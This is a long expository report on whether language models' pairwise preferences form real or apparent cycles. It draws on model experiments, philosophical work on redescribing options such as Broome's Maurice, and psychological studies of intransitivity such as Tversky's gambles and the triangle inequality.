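# Real and apparent intransitivity in the preferences of language models

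## What is a preference cycle, and when does a language model show one?

A preference cycle is a pattern of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether people really have such preferences or only seem to. The same question now arises for language models, because their choices between pairs of options sometimes form a cycle.

Danielle Ensign, in *Llama 3.2 1B has non-transitive preferences*, a set of seven slides, gives a small example. Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model from Meta, with about a billion parameters. Ensign's prompt, which carries the date 30 March 2025, tells the model that it will get two prompts and should answer only one. Prompt A and Prompt B follow, each of the form "What is ___?", and Ensign begins the model's reply for it with the words "I will answer Prompt". The letter that comes next is the model's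 choice. Three of the pairs form a cycle, and each choice comes with a reason:

| Favoured question | Probability | Other question | Probability | Reason attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a problem? | 0.493 | What is night? | 0.434 | a problem is more specific, night more abstract |
| What is night? | 0.424 | What is a party? | 0.370 | easier to explain |
| What is a party? | 0.482 | What is a problem? | 0.422 | a party is tangible, a problem too open-ended |

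Each reason sounds sensible by itself, but "a problem" is described as the more specific topic in the first row and as too open-ended in the last. Whether such reasons had anything to do with the choices is a separate question. Ensign lists two more cycles, one through water, company and school, and another through four questions, from time to night to party to world and back to time.

She gives serious caveats. The model almost always chose whichever question came second, a habit that researchers call position bias, so she ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The two numbers in a row add up to less than 1, presumably because some probability went to continuations other than the two letters. Rescaled to add up to 1, they show only a small preference, with each favoured question getting about 53%. She suspects that she was mostly measuring mode collapse (a trained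 model's tendency to fall back on a few outputs whatever the input), and wonders whether most research on model preferences does the same. A different wording might change the result. The cycles also didn't seem to carry over to two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which behaved oddly in other ways.

So the slides establish very little about language models in general, but they are a good place to start because the example is small enough to analyze in detail.

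### Preferences and rankings

Researchers usually test what a model prefers with a forced pairwise choice, in which it must pick one of two options and cannot reply "neither" or "it depends". In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". On this test, a model prefers x to y if it chooses x over y, or if it does so more often than not when asked repeatedly.

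Choice theory usually requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober call transitivity a principle that most major theories of decision share, and they call for evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before concluding that an individual has violated it.

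When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, the options fall into a ranking, and each can receive a number, its utility, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters. A cycle rules out any such scale, and the proof takes two lines:

- A over B and B over C require U(A) > U(B) > U(C), and therefore U(A) > U(C).
- C over A requires U(C) > U(A).

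In this report, a preference is a regularity in a model's choices, and the word does not imply that the model experiences or wants anything. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) also uses the word in this "as if" sense, meaning that the model behaves as if its choices came from an ordering of the options, whatever goes on inside it.

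There is evidence for keeping the word that narrow. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven recent models rank outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. They then had the models write pieces such as essays and grant abstracts, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. A panel of other language models, blind to the conditions, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The same judges could detect a difference when the models were simply urged to do well, preferring that work in 76.8% of its comparisons. A model can evidently rank outcomes quite consistently without the ranking affecting how well it writes.

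### How a model's choice becomes a number

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If u(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random shock and the chooser takes the highest total. With people, the economist has to infer the values from behaviour. With a model whose weights are public, anyone can read off the scores for "A" and "B" in a single pass, without drawing an answer at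 all.

Temperature controls how much randomness affects the model's choice of token. Near zero, the model nearly always produces the token with the highest score, and at very high temperatures it picks almost evenly from the entire vocabulary. If the score of "A" is 0.13 higher than that of "B", the model picks A in about 53% of the cases where it produces one of the two at temperature 1, and in about 79% at temperature 0.1. For a one-token answer to a fixed prompt, temperature therefore changes how often the model picks the most likely answer, but not which answer is most likely.

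Averaging over two orders can hide a cycle when the temperature is near zero. For any pair where the model favored the second question in both of Ensign's orders, it would pick the second question both times, and the pair would be tied. These ties could make her cycle disappear with no change to the model. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using the scores. They measure the gap between the first and second options, swap the options, measure the gap again, and halve the difference between the two gaps, which cancels any fixed bonus for a position.

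Companies that sell access to their models often hide the scores, so researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, defines the preference probability as the share of times the model chooses an option over all repetitions and both orders, at temperature 1.0. Chawla and colleagues use openly available models but also sample, asking about every pair from a set of 50 items in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. Several of their models write out their reasoning before answering. Random draws at every step of that reasoning can change the final letter, so no single pass gives the probability of the choice, and the practical way to estimate it is to run the model repeatedly.

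Shares estimated by counting answers have sampling error. It takes roughly 900 answers per pair to put a 53% share two standard errors away from an even split. In a study with ten or twenty answers per pair, cycles as weak as Ensign's would appear or disappear by chance.

### How often cycles turn up

Someone who flips a coin for every choice will produce a cycle in one triple out of four on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. A few cycles among many triples are therefore no surprise, and the rate of cycles is more informative than whether any occur. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from 500 outcomes and found that the rate fell as models grew, to below 1% in the largest models they tested in early 2025.

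In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first, giving them choices between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. They looked only at triples in which the first two choices formed a chain, and measured how often the third choice agreed with it. Random choices would score 0.5. Four models scored 1.000. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 0.857, which means its third choice contradicted the first two in about one chain in seven.

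Cycles thus look uncommon in capable models, at least on these materials. But three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will mostly be far apart in the model's preferences, and hardly any chooser has cyclic preferences over such options. If cycles occur, they are probably among options the model values almost equally, and an average over random triples will barely reflect them. A low count also does not show that a single ranking produces the choices. Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test than counting cycles to seven openly available models and four kinds of comparison, and in nearly every case they rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking with random noise.

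### Why cycles matter

The classic argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate who holds contract A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the candidate has contract A again and $60 less. But a candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of offers so that the dean asks for the fee at the start. Refusing would lead by foreseeable steps to B, which the candidate likes less than keeping A and paying the fee, so the candidate pays. Buchanan and Foster apply the argument to delegated decisions: if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can keep taking money from the person the model acts for.

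Cycles also undermine a common way of measuring what models value. A full comparison of 500 outcomes would need 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues ask about a selection of pairs and fit a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), with

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted scale then supplies an answer for every pair, including those that nobody asked about. Autenrieth applies the same model to educational scenarios.

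The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use when they train language models on human judgements, gives each response one score, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways human judgements break the assumption that each response has a single score. People's preferences can cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons, and the judges can disagree with one another.

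In both models the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, so neither can represent a cycle, and a real cycle in the data can show up only as a slightly worse fit. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, averaged over language models and topics. That is a good fit, but the rankings were still wrong on about one choice in eighteen, and some of those choices could be part of cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a richer model that can represent a cycle directly because it gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score.

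The assumption of transitivity matters just as much when a language model judges other models' work. A popular shortcut is to compare every system with one baseline and rank the systems by how well they do against it. This makes sense only if the judge's preferences are transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) examined this in AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation framework, and found that the judges' preferences were not transitive.

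### Five explanations of a cycle

When a model's answers do form a cycle, at least five things could be responsible.

- The format of the question may produce it, for instance if the model leans towards the second option or towards a certain letter, and leans harder in some pairs than in others.
- The model may have a single ranking and depart from it at random, so that a limited number of answers happens to fall into a circle.
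- The model may follow one consistent ranking on some occasions and a different one on others, and the pooled answers may cycle although none of the rankings does.
- The model may assume something about an option that the description leaves out, and if the assumption changes from pair to pair, one label covers two different options.
- The model may compare options in a way that has no ranking behind it, valuing each according to what stands next to it.

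Only the last of these is a genuine cycle, one that remains after the other four explanations have been ruled out. Ensign's procedure rules out some of them. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias towards the second question, and because her figures are averaged probabilities, not counts of answers, random variation in sampling does not explain them. Other wording effects remain possible, as she notes, as do a mixture of rankings and an assumption that changes between pairs. For example, the model might read "a party" as a celebration when the alternative is "night" and as a political organisation when the alternative is "a problem". It would then be choosing among four questions, and its preferences would not form a cycle.

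## Can an unstated feature of the options explain a cycle away?

Philosophers have long explained some cycles by saying that the chooser faces four options where the description lists three. They usually call this reindividuation, because it changes what counts as one option, though redescription is a plainer name. It accounts for some cycles that look sensible, but it can explain away any cycle, and most of the debate is about where to limit its use.

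The best-known example is Maurice, a character in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, and visiting Rome over mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences are H > R > M > H, where H, R and M are the three options and > means "preferred to".

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out Maurice's explanation. He prefers home to Rome because visiting cities bores him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since he regards that as cultured.

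So "home" covers two things that Maurice values differently. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, treats them as separate options. Let H(R) be staying at home when Rome was on offer, and H(M) staying at home when mountaineering was on offer. Maurice's preferences are then

H(R) > R > M > H(M).

The cycle has gone, because the option at the top is no longer the option at the bottom.

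Mamou retells a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host lets a guest choose between two pieces of fruit and will eat the other one. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices also form a cycle. The unstated feature is politeness, since taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one. If we treat the big apple as two options, B(O) when the alternative is an orange and B(S) when it is the small apple, the order is B(O) > O > S > B(S), which has no cycle.

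Maurice's three choices alone do not show which option to split. They also fit M(H) > H > R > M(R), which splits mountaineering, perhaps because it feels brave only when the alternative was staying home, and R(M) > M > H > R(H), which splits Rome. The reason for splitting "home" is that Maurice mentions cowardice, so the redescription depends on his explanation as well as his choices.

### The emptiness objection

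Broome noticed that redescribing the options can remove any cycle. In the cycle A > B > C > A, we can call the first option A(B) when the alternative is B and A(C) when the alternative is C. The preferences become A(B) > B > C > A(C), which is a consistent ranking. If everyone may redescribe options like this, nobody can violate transitivity, so requiring it rules nothing out.

Filipović illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, who only wants the highest return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. These feelings have no bearing on returns. Yet splitting Fiat into two options according to the alternative gives F(R) > R > V > F(V), which makes Herb's preferences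 as consistent as Maurice's.

Broome was challenging a theory of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a Humean as someone who believes that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and cycles are a standard example. But if redescription can remove every cycle, the moderate view loses one of its main differences from the extreme one. Transitivity is the simplest consistency rule, and Filipović points out that the same problem affects the others.

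### Broome's remedy

Broome's solution is to limit the splitting. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. In a second version, people may describe their options as finely as they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes that no justifier separates. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition.

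Both versions rule out Herb's preferences, assuming that his odd dislikes are not justifiers. On the first, Fiat is a single option, so his preferences form a cycle. On the second, F(R) and F(V) are separate options, but Herb has to be indifferent between them. His choices give F(R) > R > V > F(V), so transitivity requires him to prefer F(R) to F(V). He cannot do both, so he must give up at least one of his original preferences.

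For Maurice, the answer depends on whether it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing to go mountaineering, as he believes. Broome ties justifiers to goodness, so a difference counts as a justifier if it makes an outcome better or worse. If staying at home after refusing is cowardly, H(M) is worse than H(R) and Maurice's preferences are fine. Mamou reads the principle as treating the two versions of home as one outcome, but that follows only if it isn't cowardly.

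A Humean can't accept either version. A rule that demands indifference forbids a particular preference, however well it fits with the person's other preferences, and Humeans deny that rationality can do this. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either accept that transitivity is an empty requirement or stop being a Humean.

The remedy also requires us to decide what counts as a justifier. Filipović, following the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, changes Maurice's story to show why this is difficult. In the new version, Maurice expects to watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. But Filipović argues that we can't settle this without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings at home as different,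 which is the question the justifier was supposed to answer. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative, but if we exclude it, Maurice has to ignore something that bothers him.

The circularity is less serious for cowardice, because people can often agree that an act was cowardly without first agreeing on which preferences are rational. The problem is much more serious for private feelings, which include many of the features that people might use to explain a cycle.

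### A preference that no choice can reveal

Broome's remedy depends on whether Maurice may prefer H(R) to H(M), but no choice could show that he does. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, defines preference by what a person would choose, as economists often do. This works for home and Rome but not for the two versions of home, because each is defined by what else was available. If Maurice stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he gets H(R); when he could have gone mountaineering, he gets H(M); and when he could have done either, he gets a third version. No set of options contains both H(R) and H(M).

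Other pairs have the same problem as the two versions of home. Ranking four options involves six comparisons, and Maurice can face only three of them.

| Comparison | Can Maurice face this choice? |
|---|---|
| H(R) over R | Yes, as home or Rome |
| R over M | Yes, as Rome or mountaineering |
| M over H(M) | Yes, as mountaineering or home |
| H(R) over M | No, because offering mountaineering turns H(R) into H(M) |
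| R over H(M) | No, because offering Rome turns H(M) into H(R) |
| H(R) over H(M) | No, because no set of options contains both |

The first three rows are the choices that formed the cycle. Transitivity adds the last three, which no choice can test. Broome therefore concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that even a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of "practical preferences", meaning preferences between things a person could actually choose between.

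The philosopher James Dreier proposed in 1996 that imagination could supply the missing preference. Maurice can't choose between H(R) and M, but he can ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. His redescribed preferences are transitive if he would and intransitive if he wouldn't, so transitivity still rules out some preferences even after the split.

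Mamou argues that this test gives the wrong answers, using two variations on Maurice. Mauricette makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more, so she prefers it to the mountains. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she has no reason to prefer H(R) to M, and she fails the test. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer H(R) to M. She passes, although it is her homesickness that explains her cycle.

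Part of the trouble is that the question is about the wrong option. Mauricette's unstated feature is the homesickness she would feel in Rome, so she should be asked whether she would prefer Rome to home if she could go without feeling homesick. Mamou considers a similar amendment, in which people check all the imaginary comparisons, but objects that this is a lot to ask of someone before we call her rational.

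Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier. Filipović points out that Herb could easily say he prefers F(R) to Volkswagen because he likes Fiat when it appears next to Renault. He can supply every other imaginary preference too, so he passes. Dreier's question can expose a chooser who has never thought about why he chooses as he does, but it won't expose one whose whims are consistent enough.

Some other ways to get indirect evidence use real choices. Suppose one friend is about to offer Maurice home or Rome, another is about to offer him home or mountaineering, and he can decide which friend to meet. He knows that he would stay at home in the first case and go mountaineering in the second. If he chooses to meet the first friend, that suggests he prefers H(R) to M. But avoiding the second friend might itself seem cowardly to him, so it might be better to let chance decide which friend turns up and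 see whether he is relieved.

Excuses are also informative. If Maurice stays at home after refusing a mountaineering trip and would pay for a doctor's note that makes the refusal look respectable, he is choosing whether to look cowardly while staying at home. He can make this choice because the two ways of staying at home are described by whether he looks cowardly, which is what matters to him, and not by the trip he turned down.

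### Mamou's defence of the moderate Humean

Mamou thinks Broome is using decision theory for something it isn't meant to do. The theory always starts from a description of a decision, which is assumed to include everything the chooser cares about. When a textbook describes bets on the colour of a ball from an urn and lists only the money, the assumption is that nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. If somebody did, the colour would belong in the description of the outcomes.

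Maurice can therefore describe his situation with three options or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. His preferences are irrational if the description with three options is complete, but not if the one with four is. Transitivity is a real constraint either way. Deciding which description is correct belongs to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, which Mamou thinks philosophers should develop.

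Mamou supports this division with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Researchers usually call these answers inconsistent because the numbers are the same, but this assumes that "saved" and "not die" describe the same outcome to the people choosing. Mamou argues that if the same theory judged both the description and the choice, we could never tell which was wrong.

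Mamou is right that transitivity is not empty once the description is fixed, but this only moves the problem to the earlier stage of choosing the description. Filipović replies that Herb cares a great deal about whether Volkswagen is the alternative, so a complete description of what matters to him has to include that. Almost anyone with cyclic preferences values some option differently depending on the alternative, and if a complete description must include that difference, the cycle will almost always disappear. Mamou could prevent this by limiting what counts as relevant, but then he would need the kind of restriction Broome was asking for. Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at this earlier stage.

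So Mamou's defence clears Maurice if he really cares about cowardice, and it can't tell us whether he does.

### Accepting the cycle

Other writers accept Maurice's options as described and reject the claim that rational preferences must be transitive. Veit notes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that critics have challenged transitivity for over seventy years and that some economists have developed theories without it.

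Filipović himself proposes defining options by what a person can have regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then the same option whatever Maurice turned down. An option's history can still matter if it comes with the option, so a stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100. But cowardice is part of Maurice's reasons for ranking his options, not part of the options themselves. On this view his preferences really are cyclic, and Filipović thinks they can be rational. He adds that only options defined this way can be traded, so redescribing them would not protect Maurice from a money pump.

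But if transitivity doesn't apply to Maurice, we need another way to explain what is wrong with Herb's choices. Following the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Filipović suggests judging a way of choosing by how well it performs in a particular environment. Herb would presumably fail, because his feelings about car makers don't improve his returns. Filipović describes the proposal as only a brief draft, and he doesn't yet specify which cycles are acceptable.

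Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, also denies that rationality requires transitive preferences, and focuses on the logic of the arguments for that requirement. If he is right, a cycle alone does not show that either Maurice or Herb is irrational, so his conclusion does not distinguish a good explanation of a cycle from a bad one.

Anand had also shown in 1990 that redescription can turn transitive preferences into intransitive ones. This sounds surprising, but it is easy to construct a case. Suppose someone prefers oranges to apples, apples to pears and oranges to pears, and picks fruit from three plates:

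- With an orange on the left plate and an apple on the middle one, she picks the left plate.
- With an apple on the middle plate and a pear on the right one, she picks the middle plate.
- With an orange on the right plate and a pear on the left one, she picks the right plate.

If we describe her options as plates, she prefers the left plate to the middle one, the middle to the right, and the right to the left. A bad description of the options can therefore create a cycle as well as hide one.

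*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) gives the most detailed argument that cyclic preferences can be rational. In its example, Fred is choosing lunch from a $2 slice of pizza, a $4 plate of spaghetti and a $6 saltimbocca (a veal dish). Price aside, he likes spaghetti more than pizza and saltimbocca more than spaghetti. A $2 difference hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference matters a lot. So he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, but pizza to saltimbocca.

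Baumann represents this by giving values to the differences between meals instead of to the meals themselves. Fred prefers whichever meal has the greater total advantage.

| Preference | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

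The taste advantages add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6. The price differences don't, since two steps of 0.001 would make 0.002, but the last row has 0.799. The cycle depends on this mismatch, because if both columns added up, the three totals would sum to zero and could not all be positive. With 0.002 in the last row, pizza would lose to saltimbocca by 0.598.

Baumann concludes that a cycle can be rational when a person uses at least two criteria and at least one of them is non-linear in this way. In his view, someone who cares only about the taste of fruit is still irrational if they prefer bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas.

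One might reply that Fred has forgotten to add up small amounts of money, and that he should work out what each lunch is worth to him and compare them. Baumann answers that no option has a value of its own, because people can only judge how desirable something is by comparing it with something else. His argument depends heavily on this claim. The numbers show that cyclic preferences can follow an orderly rule, but not that the rule is reasonable. Readers who think a lunch can have a value of its own will still believe that Fred has made a mistake. Experiments are needed to test whether people do value options only by comparison.

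Baumann's account can cover Maurice if Maurice always weighs comfort against courage. Going to Rome would be barely braver than staying at home, and mountaineering barely braver than going to Rome, but mountaineering would be much braver than staying at home. Fred's numbers then produce Maurice's cycle, with comfort in place of taste and courage in place of price. In Broome's story, however, cowardice matters in only one of the three pairs. Baumann avoids examples like that because critics can reply that transitivity naturally fails if the rules change between choices. He also rules out cycles that mix good and bad options. If fear makes mountaineering a bad option for Maurice and home is a good one, Baumann too would call it irrational to prefer mountaineering to home.

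Baumann has a further objection to redescription. Suppose we label every option, not just "home", by its alternative, so that H(R) means H when the alternative is R. Maurice's preferences are then H(R) > R(H), R(M) > M(R) and M(H) > H(M). No option appears twice, so there is no cycle, but transitivity doesn't apply either, because it requires two preferences that share an option. Baumann concludes that it is better to keep the ordinary descriptions and accept that some rational preferences are intransitive.

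### A test for unstated features

Broome asks whether it would be rational to care about a feature. To explain why someone's choices form a cycle, we only need to know whether the feature affected those choices, and experiments can help to establish that. The debate suggests two requirements for such an explanation. First, whoever proposes the feature must specify it before the test, including which pairs it affects and in which direction. Second, changing the feature while offering the same two options must change the choice.

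The first part is necessary because anyone can invent a suitable feature once the cycle is known. The second part requires changing something other than the alternative. Suppose Maurice has just received a medal for bravery, so nobody, including Maurice, could now mistake a week at home for cowardice. If cowardice explains his cycle, he should now choose home over mountaineering. His choice between home and Rome should stay the same, because cowardice never affected it. In Sen's example, the host could mention that she doesn't like apples and won't eat the one that is left. The guest should then take the big apple.

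The feature has to be specified precisely. In Filipović's version Maurice doesn't want to be a coward, while in Mamou's he doesn't want to look like one. If nobody else will ever find out about the mountaineering invitation, Mamou's Maurice should stay at home, but Filipović's should still go. To test the version in which Maurice would feel silly, one could cancel the documentary.

Herb's explanation fails this test. He says his choice depends on whether Volkswagen is the alternative, and nobody can change that without taking Volkswagen out of the choice. Filipović also gives Herb a more specific reason. Herb expects Italian car makers to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. If this is his reason, he should also reject Fiat in favour of other German manufacturers, and he should change his mind if he learns that the "German" company is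 really French. If he does both, the feature did influence his choices, even though it is a terrible reason for buying shares. The test therefore allows some features that Broome would reject, because it checks what explains a choice and not whether the choice was rational.

Fred's case is different because the food and the price are stated in every pair. An unstated feature might still explain his cycle, such as embarrassment at ordering the most expensive dish. If he orders alone and the cycle remains, that explanation is probably wrong. Each plausible feature that fails such a test makes pair-dependent valuation more likely, although there could be another feature that nobody has thought to test.

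## How do experimenters tell a real cycle from error and changing preferences?

Unlike the fictional Maurice and Fred, real people don't choose the same way every time. Someone who takes spaghetti over pizza on Monday may take pizza on Tuesday. If an experimenter asks about each pair only once, a cycle in the answers could come from a slip, a change of mind or a lasting pattern. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these apart, and much of the argument concerns one set of five gambles.

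### Tversky's gambles

Because people's choices vary, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, defined preference by majority, the same rule that researchers apply to a model's repeated answers. The matching version of transitivity is weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x over y) ≥ ½ and P(y over z) ≥ ½, then P(x over z) ≥ ½.

A person with one fixed ranking who errs less than half the time on every pair will always satisfy this condition, so Tversky argued that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation. Several earlier experiments had looked for violations and found no significant ones. Tversky designed five gambles to produce violations, each paying the stated sum or nothing.

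| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. From one gamble to the next, the black part grew by 15 degrees, which is easy to overlook next to a printed drop of 25 cents in the payoff. Tversky expected some people to ignore the 15 degrees and choose the higher payoff whenever they compared neighbouring gambles. He expected the same people to notice the 60-degree difference between a and e and choose e. Anyone who did both would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

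In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times from each of the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the higher payoff between neighbours but chose e over a. Because he selected them this way, the study can't show how common cycles are, but he only wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all. The eight returned once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs four times per session, making 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

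Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's significance tests rejected it for five of them. Yet the participants told him afterwards that they were almost certain their preferences were transitive. Every violation went in the direction he had predicted, whereas random violations should have gone in both directions equally often.

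He also checked whether the spacing of the gambles mattered. Of 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Six met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in payoff smaller. This supports his view that the original gambles worked because neighbouring gambles looked nearly the same in probability but clearly different in payoff.

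### Why a majority cycle is not enough

Defining preference by majority can make reasonable choices look irrational, as Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate with a story. A doctoral student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses the one nearer to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in a different building each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Jim sees this cycle and begins to doubt that she is rational.

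| Day | Her ranking by distance | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Each column contains two yeses, so over the term she makes each of the three choices two times in three. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, yet her preferences are not cyclic on any day. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in 1785. If three voters hold these three rankings, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Unlike Maurice's cowardice, the adviser's location does not depend on which pair is on offer, so treating one option as two, depending on its alternative, would misdescribe the case.

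The table also shows how strong a cycle a mixture of orderings can produce. Every row has two yeses, and no consistent ranking could have three, because three would be a cycle. If we average the number of yeses over many occasions, the result therefore can't be more than 2. This average is just the sum of the three choice probabilities, which gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

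The limit of 2 holds whichever rankings a person uses and however often they use each one. Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, since 3 × ⅔ = 2. If all three majorities in a cycle are larger than two-thirds, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain them, but a mixture can explain weaker cycles. Ensign's cycle in Llama 3.2 1B, with three majorities of about 53%, adds up to only 1.6. The sum also can't be less than 1, because every consistent ranking gives at least one yes.

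Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate the triangle inequality. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. The adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity because his majority choices form the ranking A, B, C. But he chooses C over A 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. If he followed a consistent ranking on every occasion, even one that changed between occasions, he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if either adviser is irrational, it is Bob's.

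### A second look at Tversky's data

Five gambles form ten sets of three, and a cycle can run in two directions in each set, so a person's choice probabilities have to satisfy 20 triangle inequalities to fit a mixture of orderings. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit such a mixture.

Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit of 2 at least once. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of participant 1's sum is about 0.17, so 2.15 could easily come from someone whose true sum is 2. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all 20 inequalities together, they found that participant 1's choices were compatible with a mixture (p = 0.34). Only participant 3 clearly violated the limits (p = 0.01), and participant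 6 was borderline (p = 0.05).

Tversky also tested weak stochastic transitivity incorrectly. He judged violations against a standard chi-square distribution, which is not valid when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data violate them. Iverson and Falmagne pointed this out in 1985, and with their correction only one participant's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

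They also warn against judging people by how many cycles their answers contain. Suppose someone choosing among 102 options, numbered from 0 to 101, always prefers the higher number. Reversing only the choice between 0 and 2 creates one cycle, which runs through 1. Reversing only the choice between 0 and 101 creates 100 cycles, one through each number in between, although the person has still departed from a perfect ranking by a single choice. Counting cycles can still be useful for other purposes. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) use the proportion of cycles to judge how good a ranking of pictures or drinks is, and expect more cycles when the options are similar in value.

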